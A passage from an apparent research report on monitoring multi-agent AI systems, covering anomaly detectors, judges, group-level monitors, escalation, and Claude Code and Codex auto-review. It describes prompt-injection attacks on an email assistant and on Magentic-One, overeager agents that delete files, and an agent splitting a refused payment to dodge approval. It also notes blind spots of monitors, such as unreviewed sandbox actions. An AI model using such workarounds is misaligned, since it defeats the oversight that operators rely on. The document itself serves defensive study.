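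s(t) = α · ‖x̂_t − x_t‖² + β · (1 − cos(x̂_t, p))

Here x_t is the vector for the actual step and x̂_t is the prediction. The first part of the score grows with the distance between them. The vector p is a prototype that represents a typical normal step, and the second part grows as the prediction points away from it. Shen and colleagues added the prototype to help with early steps, when there is little history to predict from. The weights α and β balance the two parts. If the score exceeds a limit, a correction agent revises the step before any other agent reads it.

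The history matters because a faulty step on its own looks much like a normal one. When Shen and colleagues represented steps as vectors without context, the average faulty step was 0.25 away from the average normal step, while the spread among normal steps was 1.45. MASC uses the history of every agent in the group, so it too goes beyond a local monitor, although each alert concerns one agent's step.

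Without access to the correct answers, MASC scored a faulty step higher than a normal one 76% to 78% of the time on logs of real failures (chance would be 50%). It identified the exact faulty step in only about 21% of cases.

Even this modest accuracy helped when the system could correct itself. On school mathematics problems, MASC with its correction agent raised average accuracy from 87.1% to 89.6% across three topologies. When a GPT-4o mini judge flagged the steps instead, accuracy fell to 86.2%, probably because the judge's false alarms caused the correction agent to rewrite correct steps. A weak monitor can therefore be worse than none if its alerts trigger automatic changes.

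### Language-model judges

A judge can give a reason for each alert, and it needs no record of past behaviour, so a company can use one from the first day. Its results can vary greatly between kinds of failure. In the *LumiMAS* tests, the GPT-4o judge found most of the biased answers but only a fifth of the hallucinations, and it flagged 87% of the harmless runs in the web-page test. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

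Wang and colleagues tested a newer model, deepseek-v4-flash, as both agent and judge. They ran 32 tasks in areas such as order processing three times each, and altered one decision in 72 of the 96 runs, for instance by making the agent select the wrong order. The judge caught all 72 faults and interrupted none of the 24 clean runs. With only 24 clean runs, the actual false alarm rate could still be above 10%. The judge could also read the tool results and the state of the system, which often contain the evidence needed to recognise a wrong decision.

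The same experiment shows why the timing of an alert matters. When the agent tried to repair its work only after a run had failed, the final result was correct in 99% of runs, but only half of the runs avoided unsafe operations. An update to the wrong order left a permanent record even if the agent later reversed the update. When the judge could interrupt a run, 87.5% of runs avoided unsafe operations. In the rest, the agent had taken an irreversible action before the next check.

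Wang and colleagues report that language-model judges locate errors less accurately as a record grows, partly because they tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. One response is to train a smaller model for this task alone. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on more than 60,000 runs, half of them normal and half with a planted anomaly. It outputs a verdict and the number of the first wrong step, so that the agent can go back to the step before it without restarting the task. They report that it outperformed general-purpose models, which struggled to detect the anomalies and did even worse at locating them. But they planted the training and test anomalies with the same method, which gave the specialised model an advantage it would not have with real faults.

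A company can also check an agent by having it repeat its work. *LumiMAS* tested this by having agents repeat each task three more times and flagging any answer that disagreed with the majority. This caught 83% of hallucinations but also flagged 46% of harmless runs, and it took about 13 seconds. The check would miss an agent that chose the account number in the footer every time, because its answers would all agree.

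### When normal behaviour is wrong

All the methods that learn from past runs detect anomalies, which are not always failures. One of the three types of anomaly in *TrajAD* is a run that completes its task but wastes steps. In the invoice system, an agent that stops to ask a supplier about a changed account takes longer than usual and uses a tool it rarely needs, so a monitor may flag it even though it is being careful. An agent that carelessly copies the finance company's number takes the usual time and writes a record in the usual form, so the monitor may miss the error.

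A fluent wrong answer is also hard for a judge to detect. The finance company's number is on the invoice, and a stronger model reading the same records would have no better evidence against it.

Baselines also go out of date when the system changes. *LumiMAS* modified a travel-planning system after training its detector. Rewording one agent's description raised the false alarm rate only from 25% to 27%, but giving the agents a new tool for checking the weather raised it to 89%. Updating the underlying model could have a similar effect. *LumiMAS* trained separate detectors when it replaced GPT-4o mini with o3-mini, which produced shorter logs.

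Retraining takes minutes, but collecting new normal runs takes longer. At 10,000 invoices a month, the company would need about six days to collect 2,000 runs. During that time it would have to accept many false alarms, switch the detector off, or rely on rules and judges. It could avoid this by running the updated agents on old invoices before deploying them.

But if the company recalculates the baseline every week, the monitor comes to treat a slowly growing fault as normal. If an agent was wrong from the start, its errors are part of the baseline immediately. Suppose the reading agent has always taken the last account number on the page. Most invoices show only one number, so this rarely causes errors, and the few that occur enter the training data as normal runs. The z-score stays near zero, the cumulative sum does not grow, and the autoencoder learns to reproduce the mistake. Before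 using past runs as a baseline, the company would have to check a sample of them against evidence from outside the system, such as account numbers that suppliers have confirmed by telephone. The sample should include plenty of invoices with more than one account number, since a random sample might contain none of the errors.

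## Group-level monitors: failures that no single agent's record shows

Local monitors miss failures in which each agent's own record looks normal. Reid and colleagues describe a simple case in which several agents share a daily allowance of calls to a paid service. None of them uses an unusual amount, but together they exhaust the allowance well before it resets, and all their tasks stall. A monitor that adds up the agents' calls could raise an alert before the allowance runs out.

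### Adding up small signals

Suppose the shared supplier file develops a fault that slows down every lookup, and on the next invoice each of the twelve agents takes 1.3 standard deviations longer than usual. Every local monitor calculates a z-score of 1.3, which is below its threshold of 2, and raises no alert. A group-level monitor can pool the twelve scores:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₂) / √12

The sum of twelve independent z-scores has a standard deviation of √12, about 3.46, so dividing the sum by √12 brings the standard deviation back to 1. Here Z is 15.6 / 3.46, or 4.5, which is far above the threshold. A cumulative-sum detector on a single agent would also catch this drift, but only after about seven invoices, while the pooled monitor needs one invoice from each agent.

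The calculation assumes that the agents' ordinary variations are independent, which is unlikely here. The agents may share a model, a server and a file, so a busy morning slows all of them at once. If the scores of any two agents have a correlation of r, the sum of n scores has a standard deviation of √(n + n(n − 1)r). With twelve agents and r = 0.3, the standard deviation is 7.18, and Z falls to 2.2. Adding more agents hardly helps, because Z cannot exceed 1.3 / √0.3, or about 2.4. If the company ignored the correlation and kept dividing by √12, about 17% of ordinary checks would exceed the threshold, instead of 2.3%.

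Pooling can also hide a failure that a local monitor would catch easily, as the table shows.

| Situation | Highest single z-score | Pooled Z, independent agents | Pooled Z, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve agents at 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| One agent at 4, the other eleven at 0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| One team of four at 1.3, the other eight agents at 0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| The same team, pooled without the other eight | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

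An agent at 4 is almost certainly behaving abnormally, but pooling it with eleven normal agents dilutes its score to 1.2. A company that replaced its local monitors with one pooled monitor would therefore detect some failures it used to miss, but miss some it used to detect. The last two rows support adding a layer in between, since a fault confined to one team can be too small for either the local monitors or the pool of twelve to detect. The scores in the pool of twelve also cancel out if one team slows down while another speeds up by the same amount. However, each additional pool can also raise false alarms.

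### Comparing what agents received

A monitor has to compare the content of several records to catch errors such as a wrong account number. Adding up processing times does not reveal these errors, because an agent can copy a wrong number at its usual speed.

Sentry's *Debugging multi-agent AI*, a blog post from a company that sells monitoring software, gives a first-hand example. A developer built a system in which one agent argued for a technical proposal, another argued against it, and a third read both briefs and was meant to write a balanced analysis, but the analyses kept leaning to one side. The agent in favour found three or four solid facts per search, while the opposing agent's search terms returned a single generic result. The third agent gave more weight to the better-sourced brief, which was reasonable given its inputs. Every step in the log had the status "ok", and the developer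 found the cause only by reading the tool results one by one.

A local rule requiring at least three search results would have caught this fault. A group-level monitor could have caught it without such a rule, by comparing the two briefs and flagging the difference in their sources.

Sometimes even a full set of records does not point to one faulty step. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that results from many individually reasonable actions. Such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group.

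### Following work through a graph

In a large system, a monitor can't compare every record with every other, so it needs a way to find the related ones. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph for this. Its nodes are the agents and tools, and each edge is one interaction between them, such as a message or a tool call.

Before any work starts, the monitor uses the system's configuration to build a graph of the possible interactions. It then builds a second graph as the agents work, adding an edge for each interaction that takes place. It checks this record at three levels.

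| Level | What the graph records | What the monitor looks for | Example from the invoice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | An agent's instructions, role and permitted tools, or the inputs and outputs a tool should have | An agent that acts outside its role, or a tool that returns something it should not | The reading agent calls the payment tool |
| Edge | The time and content of one message or tool call | Hidden instructions, or changes to a task without authorisation | A message tells the payment agent to ignore the amount on the order |
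| Path | A series of connected interactions | A known dangerous sequence, even if each step is acceptable | A new account number passes from an invoice through the supplier file to a payment, and nobody asks the supplier |

Fixed rules check the permissions, and two existing detection models check the text of messages and outputs. For the paths, a language model drafts a list of dangerous sequences from the system's configuration, and security experts correct it. He and colleagues decided not to treat every unexpected path as an attack because they thought this would cause too many false alarms. When a path matches the list, the monitor rechecks every node and edge along it with a stricter setting. If it still finds nothing abnormal, it passes the case to a person.

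The path in the last row of the table would flag the finance company's account number, but also every genuine change of bank. It would work only if the graph recorded who writes to the supplier file and who reads from it, because no agent sends the number directly to the payment agents in the other teams. He and colleagues recognise this problem in systems with shared memory, where a misleading entry may do no harm until several rounds later.

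The evidence that the method works is thin. The tests covered an email assistant with three agents and Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft. In one attack, the assistant received an email containing a request to forward a malicious link to another address. In another, a stranger asked what the user was doing, and the assistant checked the calendar and mentioned a family dinner. The attack on Magentic-One used a text file containing the claim that it could only be read by running it as a program. The program then uploaded a private file to an outside server.

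He and colleagues report that SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both systems. But they produced the traces themselves, and they don't give a catch rate, a false alarm rate or a comparison with a simpler monitor. The email attacks also follow the same route through the agents as legitimate emails, so the monitor can't have used the route to tell them apart. It must have relied on the content of particular messages and tool calls, which a local monitor could also have checked.

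The SentinelAgent paper also assumes that nobody can compromise SentinelAgent, although it runs on language models and reads the same hostile text as the agents. The paper acknowledges that SentinelAgent can hallucinate or be misled by such text.

### Comparing runs with each other

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) provides more numbers, all from synthetic data. Four of its five authors work at Reins AI, which has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring.

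One test of monitors used a system that audits company documents. Its inputs were generated bundles for 120 fictional manufacturers, each containing ten documents, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. For 100 of the manufacturers, the system ran once on clean documents and once on a version with a single planted error. For the other 20, it ran only on the clean version, for a total of 220 runs. The planted errors were wrong totals, unit prices or quantities, mismatched supplier details, and dates in an impossible order.

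Boston and colleagues deliberately chose an unfinished system with two known defects. It read every document with a template meant for invoices, and the stage that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. As a result, the system itself never reported an error, whether or not there was one.

They applied eight monitors, all based on rules or statistics, at three scopes.

| Scope | What the monitors compared | Findings | What the findings showed |
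|---|---|---|---|
| Within a run | Each document with fixed rules or with the other documents in the run | 10,136 | Mainly the misuse of the invoice template, about 46 times in every run |
| Across runs | One run with all the others | 97, spread over 41% of runs | Runs with unusually incomplete data or unusual timing |
| Structure | The number of documents expected with the number processed | 220, one in every run | A mismatch in the number of documents |

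Each scope turned up a different kind of problem. Boston and colleagues also measured how much the findings varied between runs, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It was 0.02 for the main monitor within runs, 1.25 across runs and 0 for structure. A finding that appears equally often in every run suggests a fixed defect, while one that comes and goes suggests unstable behaviour. A company can use this distinction even if it does not know the right answers.

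The structural check is also easy to copy. The invoice company could compare the number of invoices that arrive each day with the number paid, rejected or waiting. If an invoice disappeared between two agents, the totals would differ, even though each agent had correctly processed everything it received.

However, the structural finding in this experiment came from a counting error in the test software, not a fault in the system. The software included hidden files that Apple computers create alongside ordinary ones, so it expected 20 documents when there were only ten. Boston and colleagues explain this in a footnote, but their discussion still presents the mismatch as a gap between two stages of the system.

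This matters for Boston and colleagues' results on triage, the sorting of findings by urgency. They adapted four severity levels from a US military safety standard. Of the 10,453 findings, 243 were "critical" and went to a person, while the other 10,210 were "marginal" and went to automatic tracking. Of the 243, 220 were the same mismatch, reported once per run, and the other 23 reflected the system's behaviour. They describe the result as a 43-fold reduction in human review, or 445-fold if the mismatch is excluded.

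These figures do not show that the triage selected the right findings. Each monitor had a suggested severity from the start, and all 23 remaining findings came from one that the researchers had rated critical. In effect, the triage forwarded everything from two monitors and nothing from the others. Boston and colleagues do not report whether any of the 23 led a person to a fault. The misuse of the invoice template, a real defect with about 10,000 findings, went to automatic tracking without human review. A simpler rule that merged identical findings and sent a person one example of each would have brought the defect to someone's attention in the first run.

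Across the 100 pairs, the monitors' findings did not distinguish the runs with a planted error from the clean ones. Boston and colleagues had expected a difference, and they argue that the template problem masked it, because a system that misreads every document produces the same findings whatever the document contains. That is plausible, but the monitors might have missed the errors in a working system too. They mostly measured how complete the extracted data was and how long each stage took, and none seems to have compared totals or supplier names between documents. To find out, the researchers would have to repair the defects and repeat the runs, which they have not yet done.

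A comparison within a small group can hide an outlier when the outlier is included in the baseline. For the statistical checks within a run, Boston and colleagues compared each document with the mean and standard deviation of all the documents in that run, including the one under test. An extreme value increases both, so in a group of ten, no z-score calculated this way can exceed 2.85. A timing monitor with a threshold of 3 therefore could not have raised an alert, and it raised none in 220 runs. For comparisons across runs, the researchers avoided this problem by leaving the run under test out of the average.

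### How much a summary needs to contain

A group-level monitor that reads every record in full needs more and more computation as the number of agents grows. Engineers have long studied a less demanding arrangement for networks of sensors, known as decentralised detection. John Tsitsiklis's survey *Decentralized Detection* describes the basic model. Each sensor makes an observation, picks one of a few possible messages and sends it to a fusion centre, which decides between several hypotheses. In the invoice system, the local monitors would be the sensors, the group-level monitor would be the fusion centre, and the hypotheses would be "normal" and "drifting".

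The table applies this model to the twelve agents. It assumes that they drift by 1.3 standard deviations on average, that individual readings vary around that average, and that the agents are independent.

| What each local monitor sends | When the group-level monitor raises an alert | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its z-score | The pooled Z is above 2 | 99% | 2.3% |
| One bit: whether its z-score is above 0.5 | At least eight of the twelve say yes | 91% | 1.1% |
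| One bit: whether its z-score is above 2 | At least two of the twelve say yes | 83% | 2.9% |

A single bit from each monitor is enough to catch most of these drifts, but the best limit for setting that bit differs from the best limit for a local alarm. A limit of 0.5 would be useless for a local alarm because 31% of normal readings exceed it, yet it gives the group-level monitor better evidence than a limit of 2. A company whose local monitors pass on only their alerts therefore discards evidence that the group-level monitor could use.

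The local monitors do not all need different limits. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, showed that identical sensors distinguishing between two hypotheses can all use the same rule with no loss of performance as their number approaches infinity.

Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008), in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection*, studied what happens when the summaries pass through layers on the way to the centre. For a fixed false alarm rate, the probability of a miss falls exponentially with the number of nodes n, roughly as e^(−gn), where a larger g means a faster fall. A tree with a limited number of layers often has the same g as a layout in which every sensor reports directly to the centre. Under certain conditions, a tree can come close to this performance even if each intermediate node sends only one bit.

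This result supports putting a monitor over each team and another over the whole system, but not a long chain of monitors in which each passes a verdict to the next. Tsitsiklis's survey reports that chains perform poorly, and each monitor would have to fit all the earlier evidence and its own into one short message.

Tay and colleagues assume many nodes, the same kind of observation at each sensor, and errors that are independent given the true state. The exponential improvement depends entirely on that independence. The company has only twelve agents, and their errors are probably correlated. If the agents' errors are independent, the pooled monitor in the first row of the table misses 0.6% of drifts. With a correlation of 0.3, it misses about 43%, and it would still miss about 35% with an unlimited number of agents.

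### When local monitors are enough

Another branch of engineering theory can show whether a set of local monitors needs a group-level monitor. It deals with systems that move through separate events, such as messages or payments, and its central condition is called codiagnosability. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) credit the idea to Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis (2000).

*Decentralized failure diagnosis of discrete event systems* (Qiu and Kumar, 2006) defines codiagnosability for observers that do not communicate with each other or with a coordinator. A system is codiagnosable if, for every failure, at least one observer detects it within a bounded delay. An observer can be certain of a failure only when it has recorded events that could not occur in a normal run.

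Suppose a payment goes to an account other than the one on the invoice. One local monitor records the account number on the invoice, and another records the number on the payment order. Any valid number could appear in either place on a normal day, so neither monitor can detect the failure, however long it runs. The failure is therefore not codiagnosable, but a group-level monitor with both records would detect it immediately. In the case of the finance company's number, which does appear on the invoice, the group-level monitor would also need the payment history.

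Codiagnosability also doesn't guarantee that any observer can confirm that no failure has occurred. According to *Runtime Verification*, a single observer that can detect every failure can also confirm that there has been none, but this no longer holds when several observers work separately. For example, each team's monitor could report an invoice lost within that team, but none could confirm that no invoice was missing anywhere. A person who receives no alerts from three separate monitors therefore has to trust that all three worked.

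Other researchers have adapted the condition to deadlines and random behavior. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* introduces *safe-codiagnosability*, which requires at least one observer to detect the failure before the system breaks a safety requirement. In the invoice system, that means before the bank collects the payments at 16:00. *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* covers systems that behave partly at random, as language models do. Its condition is that at least one observer's probability of missing the failure becomes small enough within a finite delay, so detection need not be certain.

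All these conditions assume a complete model of what the system can do and which events each observer can record. Given such a model, Qiu and Kumar's algorithm can check the condition in time that grows only polynomially with the system's size. Nobody has such a model for an agent that can write any text and choose its own next step. A company could still apply the test to the more predictable parts of its system, such as permissions, approvals and payments. For each failure it wants to prevent, it would look for a monitor whose record could not have come from a normal run. If there is no such monitor, it has to combine records or obtain new evidence.

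### When nobody holds all the records

A group-level monitor needs access to every agent's record, and often nobody has it when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can get into this situation without noticing. If a supplier starts using its own agent to send invoices and answer questions, the company's twelve invoice agents become part of a larger system that the company does not control. Each organisation's logs, agent identities and monitors stop at its own boundary.

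Reid and colleagues describe a "population-scale monitoring gap" and cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents in posts. If an agent obeys such a post and passes the instructions on, each affected organisation may notice only a small anomaly, such as an unexpected call to an outside service. This resembles the case of the twelve agents that each scored 1.3, except that nobody can add up the scores.

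Sometimes the organisations that hold the records benefit from the failure. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software that did not use language models. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the programs had no explicit means of communicating. Each seller's record could show only sensible reactions to other sellers' prices. Customers bore the cost, so the sellers had little reason to investigate.

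If the organisations have agreed on common rules, Reid and colleagues recommend an audit trail that spans all of them. Every agent would have a lasting identity tied to an organisation accountable for it. Each organisation would sign the records of its own agents' actions, and a shared log would make any later changes detectable. A signature prevents the organisation from later presenting a different account, though it does not prove that the action took place. Data could also carry a tag showing its origin, so that investigators could trace a bad instruction or account number back through several companies.

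Whoever runs the shared environment, such as an online marketplace, could monitor the whole population of agents for patterns like simultaneous price rises. Participants would have to contribute data and report incidents, and they would test their agents together before deployment. They would also need to agree on what their terms mean, since two companies can use a field called "authorised" differently.

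The participants may not have to reveal their full records. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. This result is consistent with the theory of decentralised detection, in which short summaries can preserve much of the evidence.

The open internet may have no common rules and nobody to operate a shared monitor. Reid and colleagues suggest either restricting an agent to a narrow set of actions or having it deal with others through voluntary standards, identity registries and reputation systems. They describe this infrastructure as largely immature. Agents can also manipulate a reputation score compiled from their reports about each other.

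For the invoice company, a shared identity system might be more useful than a shared monitor. If several of the supplier's customers used the same model to read invoices, they might all switch to the finance company's account in the same week. A monitor over all of them would detect the change, but a genuine change of bank would produce the same pattern. If the supplier sent its current account number in a signed message, the local monitor on the reading agent could check the agent's number against it at 9:00 and stop the error before it reached the shared file. This would work only if the supplier's own agent signed the right number.

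## Escalation: how alerts reach stronger reviewers and people

When the group-level monitor detects the changed account at 10:00, the payment is still scheduled for 16:00. The monitor cannot phone the supplier, so the alert has to reach someone who can. Markus Kopko, a consultant quoted in Senior Executive's *How to Prevent Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (2026), calls the escalation path the weakest control in systems of agents. He points out that circuit breakers, approval limits and human overrides all depend on somebody being present, able to read the record and authorized to stop the work.

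### The path of one alert

The invoice company could escalate when a monitor's score passes a limit, when an agent attempts an action that always needs approval, or when a lower layer has refused the same agent several times. An agent can also stop and ask for help. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent that has copied the wrong number without noticing has no reason to ask.

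**Evidence to include in an alert.** According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, a payment order with a valid account number looks ordinary even if an agent changed that number earlier. The alert should therefore include the invoice, the old and new account numbers, the agent that made the change, every payment that depends on it, and the deadline. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review contributed to 105 of them, and in 31 of those the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

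The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) did not always find oversight easier when they were shown more evidence, though the study suggests that requests should at least show whether an action can be undone. Alerts can also include only what was recorded, and Partnership on AI reports in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring.

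**Who may decide.** *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends reviewers who have the expertise to evaluate the output and who do not benefit from approving it. The supervisor agent should therefore not clear an alert about its own batch, nor should a manager whose bonus depends on how many invoices are paid. Approvals should also be narrow. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user of the company's coding agent Codex can override a refusal only for that exact action and for one retry. The automatic reviewer checks the retry too, and can refuse it again.

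While an alert is under review, it would be better to lock the disputed entry in the shared file and let the agents continue with other suppliers. If all twelve agents stopped for every alert, false alarms would halt the company for much of the day. If only the first team's payment agent stopped, the other two teams could still pay the wrong account from the file.

Some systems refuse the action and let the agent look for another way to finish its task. But an agent whose payment is refused might split it into two smaller payments that need no approval. Codex's reviewer therefore returns its reason for refusing with an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround.

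The company has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers an alert. For the invoice, the alert could go to a second person after 30 minutes. If neither person has replied by 15:30, the software could remove the payment from the batch, since paying a supplier a day late usually costs less than paying a stranger. Kopko recommends setting a target for response time, giving the person alerted standing authority to halt the work, and rehearsing the recovery.

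An automatic reviewer can also fail to answer. Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code describes a system that refuses an action when its reviewing model returns no verdict. Codex handles a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose the company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and ten are harmful. A local monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, so it flags nine harmful actions and about 500 harmless ones. The company then adds a second reviewer, perhaps a stronger model, that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The company can use this reviewer in two ways.

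In a confirming arrangement, the second reviewer reads only what the local monitor has flagged, and an alert reaches the person only if both agree. If c₁ and c₂ are the two catch rates and f₁ and f₂ the false alarm rates, the combined rates are:

catch rate = c₁ · c₂ = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

false alarm rate = f₁ · f₂ = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

In an independent arrangement, the second reviewer reads every action, and either reviewer can alert the person. A harmful action gets through only if both miss it:

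catch rate = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9%

| Arrangement | Actions the second reviewer reads | Harmful actions flagged to the person | False alarms to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local monitor alone | 0 | 9 | 500 |
| Second reviewer confirms | 509 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Either reviewer can raise an alert | 10,000 | 9.9 | 690 |

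A confirming layer saves reviewers' time by filtering the first layer's alerts, but it can dismiss real ones and cannot recover harmful actions that the first layer missed. An independent layer can catch some of those missed actions, but it gives reviewers more alerts to check. In this example, switching from a confirming layer to an independent one catches 1.8 more harmful actions a day and adds about 680 false alarms, or nearly 380 for each additional catch. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to check, that is about 63 hours of work per additional catch. This would be too much work to prevent a small overpayment, but it might be reasonable to prevent an agent from publishing every customer's bank details.

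The company can also combine the two by letting either reviewer raise an alert and requiring a third, with the same rates as the second, to confirm it. The person would then receive about 8.9 real alerts and 14 false ones, which is more real alerts than the confirming pair produces and only four more false ones. The main drawback is the extra computation, since the second reviewer has to read all 10,000 actions.

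These figures all assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently, both among harmful actions and among harmless ones. If both reviewers miss the same harmful action, the independent arrangement catches nine instead of 9.9, so the second reviewer adds no catches. The confirming arrangement also catches nine, but if every false alarm of the second reviewer is also one of the first, it leaves about 200 false alarms instead of ten and saves much less attention.

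### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a language model reviews the actions instead:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later.
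2. A fast filter checks every other action. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
3. If the filter blocks an action, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If the second review also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the question goes to the user.

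This is a confirming arrangement, and Anthropic's measurements show the trade-off. The "overeager" actions in the table are real cases where an agent did more than its user had authorised, for example by deleting shared files after a vague request to clean up.

| Stage | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses among 52 real overeager actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
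| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter and slower review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If ten of 10,000 reviewed actions were harmful, the filter alone would flag about nine of them, along with about 850 harmless actions. After the second review, about eight harmful and 40 harmless actions would still be flagged. However, the miss rate estimate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Sonnet 5.

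In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that helped more than it harmed.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and it removes the results because they may contain hostile instructions. In its tests, adding both made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex also reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, and can look up missing facts.

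The choice would be important for the invoice company, because a reviewer without tool results could not determine that the account number came from the footer, or that the supplier file contained a different one an hour earlier. Anthropic accepts this limitation for coding, where the classifier rarely needs to trace where a value came from, but in accounting a value's source is often the main question.

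Auto mode also covers agents that delegate work to other agents, known as subagents. It checks at three points:

- Before a subagent starts, the classifier reviews its task and can block it. The subagent receives the task as if it came from the user, so a later check might treat everything in it as authorised.
- While the subagent works, each action goes through the same steps as the main agent's actions.
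- When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews what it did, in case hostile text misled it along the way. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning, but the main agent still receives the report.

The last check is weaker than the first because the main agent decides what to do about the warning. If a subagent returned the wrong account number, the main agent would receive it with a warning but could still use it.

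Anthropic has changed what happens when an agent reaches the limit on blocked actions and nobody is available to respond. In the original design, the run ended. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the system now refuses the action and the agent continues working. This lets the agent carry on with the rest of the task, but the run may finish before anyone learns that the agent repeatedly attempted something dangerous.

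A user's instructions can also get lost when the software shortens a long conversation. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish anything, the classifier finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, but the shortening may have removed it, much as the noon instruction to hold payments disappeared from the payment agent's context. Anthropic advises users to write a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

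OpenAI's version similarly reduces the number of interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex can act without permission. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without the reviewer, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

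The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it offers no guarantee and does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, partly because it never reviews what happens inside the sandbox. Auto mode similarly does not review edits inside the project folder. If the supplier file were in either area, the wrong number could enter it at 9:05 without review.

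### Deciding which actions to review

Partnership on AI's three factors can help a company decide where to put its reviewers. The more an agent's work resembles the second column of this table, the more it needs reliable monitoring while it acts.

| Factor | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: how serious a failure could be | Access to sensitive personal or financial data, possible legal liability, effects on health or safety, changes to critical systems | Summaries, scheduling, writing short biographies or website text |
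| Reversibility: how easily someone can undo it | Payments, deleting or overwriting data, sending messages | Work in a test environment, or through outside services that can reverse some actions |
| Affordances: what the agent's design lets it do | Choosing and combining tools freely, memory that lasts between sessions, long planning | Fixed tools and steps, no lasting memory |

Partnership on AI describes these as illustrative examples and does not give a formula for combining them. In the invoice system, stakes barely distinguish the agents, since all twelve handle financial data. Reversibility is more useful because only some actions count as irreversible: the payment, any message to a supplier and, less obviously, the change to the supplier file, which overwrites data. The company should therefore review a new account number at 9:05, before other agents use it, as well as at 16:00.

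The company could also change the action so that it needs less review. For example, if the file kept every earlier version, somebody could restore the old number, although that would not recall a payment already made using the new one. OpenAI similarly advises for Codex that if too many ordinary actions need review, the company should first adjust what the agent may do without asking, rather than teach the reviewer to approve those actions.

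Srikumar and Nguyen argue that risk should determine the level of monitoring, and observe that engineering budgets usually determine it today. They also argue that companies can't replace monitoring with restrictions on agents, because restrictions work only against failures that somebody has predicted. Any list of actions that need review has the same limit.

### How many alerts people can handle

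Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intrusions, have long had too many alerts to handle. Much of the recent data on this problem comes from surveys funded by companies that sell products to fix it, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

A 2026 Ponemon Institute survey, summarised by TechSpective (2026), found an average of 4,330 alerts a day for seven staff, who investigated 37% of them. At that rate, each person investigates about 230 alerts in an eight-hour day, spending about two minutes on each. *The State of AI in the SOC 2025* (2025), based on a survey of 282 security leaders, reports that it takes nearly an hour to act on an alert and more than an hour to investigate one. "Investigate" evidently has different meanings in the two surveys. The share of alerts that went unchecked was 63% in the first survey and 40% in the second. In the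 second, 61% of teams admitted ignoring an alert that later proved significant.

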